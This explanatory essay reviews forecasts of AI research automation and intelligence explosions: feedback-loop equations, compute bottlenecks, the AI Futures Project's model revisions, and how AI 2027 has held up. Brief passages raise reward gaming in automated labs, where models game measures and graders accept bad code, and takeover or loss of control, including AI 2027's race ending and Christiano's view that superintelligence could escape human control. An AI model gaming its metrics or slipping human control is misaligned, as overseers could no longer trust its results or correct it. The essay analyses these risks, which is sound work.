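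In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on that post noted that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

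Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated it for recent models in particular, they have attributed to hardware some progress that came from software, and the true annual gain may be more than sixfold. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress comes from algorithms, which is at least consistent with Kaplan's account.

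This makes a software-only explosion more plausible in one respect, because a company that sped up its algorithms would speed up most of its progress. But fast progress does not by itself imply a high *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing that quickly, algorithms could be improving faster than ever even though each doubling of effort produces less improvement than the last.

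Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data accounted for more of the improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than model designs did. The main advances were better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers did this work without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects automated AI researchers to be able to do it too.

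However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a company may be able to gain from filtering only once. They cite Erdil among those who think a shortage of good data could hold AI back. Adding researchers can't easily fix that shortage if the missing data are records of how people do their jobs.

### Experiments need hardware

The equation so far assumes that AI researchers need chips only to think. They also need chips to run experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a company's software improved a hundredfold, it might have a hundred times as many AI researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

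How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total research effort, however many researchers are added. With *σ* at 0.5 and equal weights on labor and compute, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the original effort.

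Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case if compute is fixed. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is the same as before, *λ* > *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, effort is the product of labor and compute, each raised to a power, and *λ* times labor's exponent must exceed *β*. If *σ* is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

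The next table applies this to the most favorable exponents used earlier (*λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3). The first doubling again takes six months. The middle rows use first Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, then the equal weights just described.

| How well researchers can replace compute | All ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Completely | 28 months |
| Partly (*σ* = 1) | 55 months |
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 136 months |
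| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 182 months |

Even partial dependence on compute removes most of the acceleration. When labor's exponent is 0.55, *r* has to exceed 1.8 for progress to speed up, and only one central estimate in the earlier table does.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But the models also grew enormously over that decade, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but this estimate is statistically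 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

These results come from 27 yearly observations, some of them partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would be harmless if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly distorted. We therefore can't tell from the data which version is right. The second is more realistic about what researchers need, since they do have to check that a method works at scale, but it relies more heavily on the weakest numbers.

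People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design cleaner tests, and learn from small models what others would learn only from large ones. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can trust experiments at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment.

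A single improvement of this kind would speed up the company's progress temporarily but would not remove the bottleneck, because the new supply of experiments would again be fixed. Research taste has to keep improving as the software does. If each doubling of efficiency also made every experiment 1.4 times as informative, ten doublings would take 60 months instead of 182, even with no other way to replace compute. Growth would then be steady, and it would accelerate if taste improved slightly faster.

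Human researchers differ greatly in taste, so AI can probably improve somewhat on the best of them. That improvement has a limit, because perfect taste would only mean picking the right experiment every time. Good taste also isn't always enough to predict which methods will fail at full scale. This reply seems good enough to rule out the bottom row of the table for the first few doublings, but it is much less convincing for the tenth.

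### When AI can do only part of the research

The loop will start to matter before AI can do every research task. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing does on those tasks. The simple equation combines the two, and it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so the model lets extra copies of an AI help only with tasks that the AI can already do.

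An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would raise output about sixfold, and on 90 percent of them more than 360-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of AI workers over more and more tasks.

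Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. The model assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Capability improves more than three times as fast as it needs to, counting only the horizon growth that came from software. Efficiency exceeds its threshold by only 7 percent.

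When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published studies and the data are weak. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Company data on how quickly models were becoming cheaper to run would therefore settle more of the question than data on all the other inputs together.

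Tadepalli's model also leaves out two large influences on the 49 percent figure. Including experimental compute would lower it, and including AI with better research taste than the best people would raise it. The method for measuring capability may also overstate it, since METR's tasks have clear goals and much research does not.

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. From past data, they take *r* to be about 1. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must then at least double research effort, or increase it by about 15 percent per point.

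The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Even if AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as its March survey suggested, that is a compound gain of 9 percent per point. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labor makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5 percent per point.

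The twelvefold average from Anthropic's October polls does not clearly change this. It would reach 15 percent only if the best internal model scored at most about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 2 points above Opus 4.8. But all of these are averages over a long period, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

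An automated research loop also needs a way to tell whether a model has really improved. Patel thinks suitable tests exist, such as measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. If she is right, scores in an automated laboratory could rise at an accelerating pace without a similar acceleration in the abilities people care about.

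### How far an acceleration could go

Some accelerations end because AI runs out of things it is good at improving. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training then needs 50.5% as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency only roughly doubles, and further work on the same process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

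Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how large a software intelligence explosion would be. Their toy model has three main inputs: the immediate speed-up when AI takes over all the research, the value of *r*, and the distance to the physical limits of software. They gave about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

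A LessWrong commenter worried that readers would mistake the model's formality for evidence. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, because nobody has good data on any of the three inputs. But the model does show that the initial speed-up can matter as much as *r*.

Toby Ord thinks a temporary acceleration is more likely than an explosion. AI will take over programming and simple experiments first, but the bottleneck may be conceptual work, which Ord already finds missing from AI's mathematics. Even if AI learned to do that work, progress might level off as the problems became more complex.

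In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds a mathematical reason for doubting the most extreme forecasts. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. But a company has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before the model can improve its successor. If a doubling of efficiency could never take less than a month, the first nine doublings in the example with *r* at 2 would be unaffected. After that, efficiency would double once a month, and twenty doublings would take 38 months instead of 31.

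Ord also points out that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without ever reaching infinity. If successive doublings took six months, three months, two months, a month and a half and so on, the first ten would take less than 18 months, but the total time would grow without limit as the doublings continued. These objections count against a literal singularity, but they have little bearing on whether superintelligence could follow automated research within two years.

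A takeoff can be short even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Take the slowest case in the first table, where *r* is 0.5, and suppose that automation immediately makes research eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about three weeks and all ten take 23 months, compared with 46 months at Epoch AI's sixfold annual rate. Five of the ten arrive in the first six months. (A one-month minimum for each doubling would add only about ten days.)

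The compute bottleneck could still prevent this, because it limits the initial jump as well as the later growth. In Greenblatt's formula, making research eight times as fast on the same chips takes about 44 times as much labor, which a company running thousands of AI researchers might well have. But if *σ* is 0.5, no amount of labor would make research more than twice as fast.

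## How the AI Futures Project builds and revises its forecast

Forecasting a date requires combining the trend in ability, the help AI gives researchers and the strength of the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project's model is the most detailed public attempt to do this. The group issued new forecasts in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026, and explained each time what had changed, so outsiders can see which assumptions change the dates.

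### AI 2027 and its critics

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The writers drafted one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

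The dates drew on a model published alongside the story. The model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where AI would count as a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher threshold than an Automated Coder. It gave a lot of weight to curves on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was that, for a given first doubling time, those curves reach infinity on the same date whether AI can now do one-hour or one-second tasks, so the forecast depends very little on what AI can do today. The curve also fitted past horizons badly. More generally, titotal thought elaborate simulations made the forecast look more rigorous than the evidence allowed.

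The modelers had released a revised version shortly before the critique came out, but titotal thought it dealt with only a minority of the objections. The revision kept the accelerating curve, which the AI Futures Project defended in December 2025 by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. That is a fair argument for some accelerating curve, but it doesn't justify choosing 10 percent.

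Lifland had also hedged by not fully trusting the model. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030. By December 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had adjusted.

### How the December 2025 model works

Before building a new model, the group considered other ways to forecast human-level AI. One is to extrapolate the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Another is to compare AI's computing power with the human brain's. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Cotra's version in 2020 gave a median of 2050. Davidson's version initially gave 2040, but with newer data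 on chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The group preferred to extrapolate from benchmark results because, by 2025, these gave more direct evidence of how much compute AI needs to do real tasks. Its model tracks "effective compute", roughly the training compute a developer would need to reach the same capability if algorithms had not improved. Effective compute rises when a company buys more chips or finds better algorithms.

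The coding stage starts from METR's chart. The modelers choose the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would have and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach it. Then they simulate how fast effective compute will grow. Growth slows if chips, money, energy or new recruits run short, and it speeds up as AI does more of the research. They run the simulation many times with different settings and get the probabilities from the spread of the results.

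Once AI can do all the coding, a company can program experiments much faster, but someone still has to choose them and interpret the results. The next stage of the forecast models how AI improves at this skill, called research taste, until it matches the top human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if faster coding speeds up research a lot. The supply of compute for experiments limits that last effect, but nobody knows by how much. The group's 90 percent interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

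Better research taste lets a researcher learn more from the same experiments. In the August 2026 update, Lifland estimated this advantage at a factor of 4 for the top researcher over the median one. An AI that went from median to top taste would therefore learn about four times as much from the same chips, even if its coding did not improve.

In the final stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Further gains in coding ability matter less and less, because the company is waiting for experiments to run. A fast takeoff usually requires what the modelers call a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability faster than the last. As in the growth equation, this depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In some runs, superintelligence follows an SAR within months. In others, the acceleration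 stops, and further progress depends on getting more chips.

| Stage | Inputs with data behind them | Main judgment calls |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | METR's time horizons; past growth in compute and staff | The horizon an Automated Coder needs; whether doublings get easier |
| Automating research taste | A few early tests of AI's research taste | AI's taste when coding is automated; how fast taste improves; how much faster coding helps |
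| Intelligence explosion | Past progress in algorithms | How quickly ideas get harder to find; how research skill carries over to other work |

Judgment calls matter more the further ahead the model forecasts. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and says he does not trust it that much on timelines either. The model gave a 43 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

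### Revisions up to August 2026

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Most of that change came from revised equations rather than new evidence. The modelers had decided that AI would speed up research less than they had previously assumed in the period before it could do all the coding.

The results clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's forecast. Three months later, he had moved a good part of the way back toward his original view.

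AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had published its enlarged task set, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80 percent horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

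In a simple calculation, Kokotajlo's change to the doubling time matters about three times as much as his change to the target. Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about one hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching the old target of three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and the lower target cuts it further to 44. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes further acceleration.

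By August the group was less happy with time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways of setting the threshold and let each author decide how to weight them.

Their favorite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extended the part above 1:

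months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. The full model's median target was 32, which would add only about four months.

The forecast date depends far more on present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to the spring of 2030, while starting from 4, the figure in Anthropic's staff survey, would bring it forward to September 2027. The target for uplift is clearer than the one for time horizons, but the starting point is much less certain.

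The other new method was based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The modelers extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same answer, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But the modelers acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

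| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Threshold | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with the AI 2027 model | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
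| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | During 2027 |

The thresholds in the table get harder in the last two rows, so the move toward earlier dates is larger than it looks. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project also had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Every forecast since then has assumed that nobody deliberately does so.

### The November 2026 update

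The AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts in less than three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's main figure was 1.9, and adding 80 percent of the 0.9 increase to 1 also gives about 1.7.

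Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. By one measure, it also came about five months earlier than in AI 2027. When the group used its model to reproduce the scenario's trend, progress reached 1.7 times its old speed only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update.

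The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
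| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use the full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast of research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further help from automation. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the modelers allow for uncertainty about the settings. This is perhaps the most informative of the simple methods because it reaches that year without any feedback loop. But it also assumes that research taste improves in step with general progress, and taste is much harder to measure than coding.

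Each ECI point now adds more uplift than earlier points did, and the AI Futures Project's ECI-based method extends that increase in a straight line. If the figures reported by Anthropic's staff are accurate, the projected arrival of an SAR is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, uplift must be rising more steeply, and the projected date moves to July.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic and cover the same few months. If hiring or extra experimental compute caused more of the company's acceleration than METR thought, several of the dates would be too early. The one method that relies directly on self-reports gives the latest date, even though staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project notes that this date may still be too late, because the method assumes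 steady exponential growth and leaves out automation.

The group got its February 2027 median date for an SAR by keeping only the existing simulation runs in which AI-attributable acceleration matched METR's estimate in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

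Some evidence supports such a high level of taste. Halstead reported in August that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organization, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But in October AI still mostly helped Anthropic's researchers and did little independent work on the most important parts of training. The filtered runs may have reached 1.7 because their values for AI's taste were too high.

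Filtering also assumes that the model is right and only its settings need changing, which is doubtful after a result to which the model gave less than a 4 percent chance. Suppose someone in August saw a one-in-five chance that the model was badly wrong about early speed-ups, and thought a corrected model would have given the November figure a 30 percent chance. After learning the figure, they should think it about 65 percent likely that the model was wrong. A wrong model could be too slow throughout, or too slow about the early speed-up but about right, or even too fast, about what follows.

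The figure of 1.7 may also be wrong. According to 凤凰网, the group acknowledged that published data support the rise in benchmark scores much better than they support AI's share of it. METR's figure for models from all developers is 1.4 times the old pace. If that is the true pace and AI caused half of the increase, AI-attributable acceleration would be 1.2, the same value the group used for May.

The authors looked for the source of the error by trying different settings and equations, but they called this work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding by AI that is almost an Automated Coder. That would fit the model's history, because the December 2025 version moved the dates later by reducing the speed-up AI provides before it can do all the coding. The November evidence suggests that this early speed-up is large. If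 so, the December version overcorrected the AI 2027 model.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. On the same condition, their individual probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. These numbers imply a very short gap between the two thresholds. An author who gives 70 percent for an SAR in 2027 and 50 percent for TED-AI by the end of that year must think TED-AI has about a 70 percent chance of arriving by then if an SAR arrives in 2027. As Tadepalli objects, METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it provides no direct evidence for that step.

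Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move earlier and gave an SAR in 2027 a somewhat less than 50 percent chance. He also complained that people should have made a large part of this update months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace of development. The criticism is reasonable, because the forecast moved so far after one report. In April, the AI Futures Project had counted AI researchers' expectations as evidence but gave them little weight because many other researchers expected slower progress. METR was more credible than the companies, though much of its evidence came from the company it was assessing.

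### How well AI 2027 has held up

A scenario with dates can also be used to forecast. For each measure, the AI Futures Project divides the actual progress by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period, which gives a pace. At a pace of 65 percent, the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to the start of the takeoff in January 2027 become about 32 months, so the takeoff would start in December 2027.

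*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside review from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September. The review noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. A delay of one month in six also implies progress at 83 percent of the predicted pace, which would put the forecast several months behind by 2027.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the overall pace AI 2027 predicted. They noted that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 percent figure depended on how they averaged, since grouping predictions by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In July they raised the overall figure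 to about 75 percent as more data came in, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The February estimate put AI's uplift to research at only 17 percent of the predicted pace, while revenue was at 80 percent. Revenue overtook the story's forecast later in the year. The chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", matched events closely. The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a national priority as it does in the story. Chinese models were about four months behind by one measure, compared with six months in the story. OpenBrain's security in the story was also better than that of the real leading companies. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than expected. That error is weak evidence about when superhuman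 AI will arrive, because public attention doesn't make capabilities advance faster.

AI 2027 also looks much too optimistic about long tasks in real workplaces. Naam found that the task lengths it implies at 80 percent success are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed among their own staff. That gap is about three times as large as the one for extrapolations of METR's chart, so the fact that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work explains only part of it.

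Uplift is the hardest measure to grade and the most important one for the forecast. It was far behind the forecast in February, but in November the group put AI-attributable acceleration five months ahead. AI's help to researchers did grow quickly in 2026, though some of the reversal may come from a change in how people estimated uplift. The group made the February estimate itself, while the November one relied on METR's judgment of private evidence. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, which made the later pace look slower.

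A good forecast should move in directions that nobody can predict, because a forecaster who knew that the next revision would bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Revisions in both directions are therefore not a fault in themselves, while a median that always moved the same way would suggest bias. The group's medians moved later in December 2025 and earlier three times afterwards, which is too few moves to show bias either way.

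New equations caused most of the December revision, new benchmark results and a lower bar for an Automated Coder caused the April one, and one outside report caused much of the November one. The December revision moved the forecast by three to five years even though the world had hardly changed. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a year of evidence, and a forecast from any single version should come with at least three to five years of uncertainty.

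Lifland's ranges were wide enough to include most of this. In December 2025 he gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. Eleven months later he considered it likely that an SAR, a harder threshold, would exist by the end of 2027.

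## From superhuman researcher to superhuman in the wider world

An AI could do AI research better than anyone alive and still not know how to win an election. If the AI Futures Project is wrong to expect only a short step from an SAR to TED-AI, fast AI research may not lead to superhuman steering for a long time. People with long timelines usually dispute this step, as Tadepalli notes, because they doubt AI companies can collect enough data from other fields. METR's report on Anthropic covers only AI research, so it isn't evidence against their view.

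### Why research skill might carry over

Patel argues that better ways of learning rarely stay in the field they came from. Researchers designed the transformer to beat existing translation systems, but it was also very good at predicting text in general and generating images. Reasoning models first succeeded at high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He considers GPT-6 a narrow system, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did.

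This history shows that progress spreads, but not that it spreads evenly. The spread is also hard to measure. Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* notes that there are no great tests of whether AI can transfer skills to new fields, because testers would need to know what the AI had trained on, and outsiders don't.

The more specific argument is that automated researchers could fix two weaknesses that keep AI from learning new jobs. One is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need far more examples than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts models at about a millionth of human efficiency during training. Companies can tolerate that when examples are plentiful, because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The other weakness is that a model can learn quickly from the documents and conversation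 in front of it but doesn't keep those lessons for the next session.

An AI without these weaknesses could join a company, watch how things are done and improve every week, as a new employee does. This ability might be very valuable in robotics. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay by Patel, notes that people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little training. The hardware is therefore already good enough, and robotics lacks software that learns as well as a person.

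At that time, Patel doubted that automated researchers would solve the problem, because it seemed odd to expect AIs that learn badly from experience to invent a good way of doing so. Less than a year later, in the essay on mathematics and AI development, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His earlier doubt was reasonable but not decisive, because inventors don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, just as aircraft designers don't need to be able to fly a plane.

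Researchers already have some candidate methods. In on-policy self-distillation, a model works on a project until it has built up a lot of useful context. Developers then give a fresh copy similar problems and train it to make the predictions the experienced copy would have made. The lessons end up in the model's weights, the numbers that store its long-term knowledge, and nobody has to grade the work. In a more speculative method, which the Dwarkesh Podcast essay calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of what it has seen and practices in it. The EfficientZero system did something like this with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice with the same two hours of play, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one.

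Neither method is a general solution yet. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports on a September 2026 debate in which Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that trains models, said that after hundreds of small updates, models start to forget general skills they learned earlier, and that this happens with distillation too. Reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds less knowledge. But researchers can measure forgetting, which makes it a good target for automated research.

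Paul Christiano has gone furthest in arguing that the step could be quick. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview, he says that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, because he expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. Such a system could start a political campaign without knowing how to run one, as long as it learned from its first few weeks of campaigning faster than its opponents did.

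Christiano's account depends on automation greatly speeding up AI research and on the resulting methods working on problems that arise outside data centers.

### What a data center can't supply

Roboticists call the difficulty of moving a skill from simulation to the real world the sim-to-real gap. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) compares walking with hammering. The startup Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, giving it years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. But when researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by trial and error, it learned an awkward grip. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand, so a small error in the simulated friction can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer.

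Lee argues that programming and mathematics resemble walking. A programming language has exact rules, and a proof that a computer accepts will probably satisfy mathematicians too. Almost every other office job involves other people, who are much harder to simulate than hammers. In the debate that 张 reports, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave a similar answer when asked why an explosion of superintelligence might still not have happened by 2036. Millidge said that AI might do superbly on every benchmark and still never get a proper hold on the real world.

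To train quickly on a task, an AI needs to repeat it many times as well as have its answers checked. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of computer use, where AI has improved more slowly than in coding. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would block them. Developers can get around this by building copies of popular websites, which should be cheap to build with AI that codes well. They can't copy an election or a court case, though. The result may take months or years, and developers can't rerun the event with one decision changed to see which decision mattered.

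Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the fullest case that automated research won't quickly produce general superintelligence. Programmers have put huge amounts of their actual work on the internet, in the form of code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasively about how to win the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect learner can't learn from examples that don't exist.

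Reed also doubts that AI could generate the missing data. Demand for a product depends on the preferences of millions of people, many of whom don't know what they want until somebody offers it to them, so the data don't exist until the product is on sale. An AI that trained alone would also have trouble telling whether it was improving. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. If graders are that unreliable for code, they are unlikely to be much use for judging a presidential campaign. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

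Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI affects the world. If the chasm is growing, faster AI research might widen it, because the research that raises scores fastest will favor tasks that can be scored.

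In the Asterisk discussion, Narayanan says that the consequences of a mistake explain much of why agents work well in some jobs and not in others. A bad draft of a report wastes a few minutes, but a bad purchase costs money. AIs also get less practice at jobs where mistakes are serious, since a company might let an AI write a thousand bad memos while it learns but not run a thousand bad payrolls.

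### How much experience is enough

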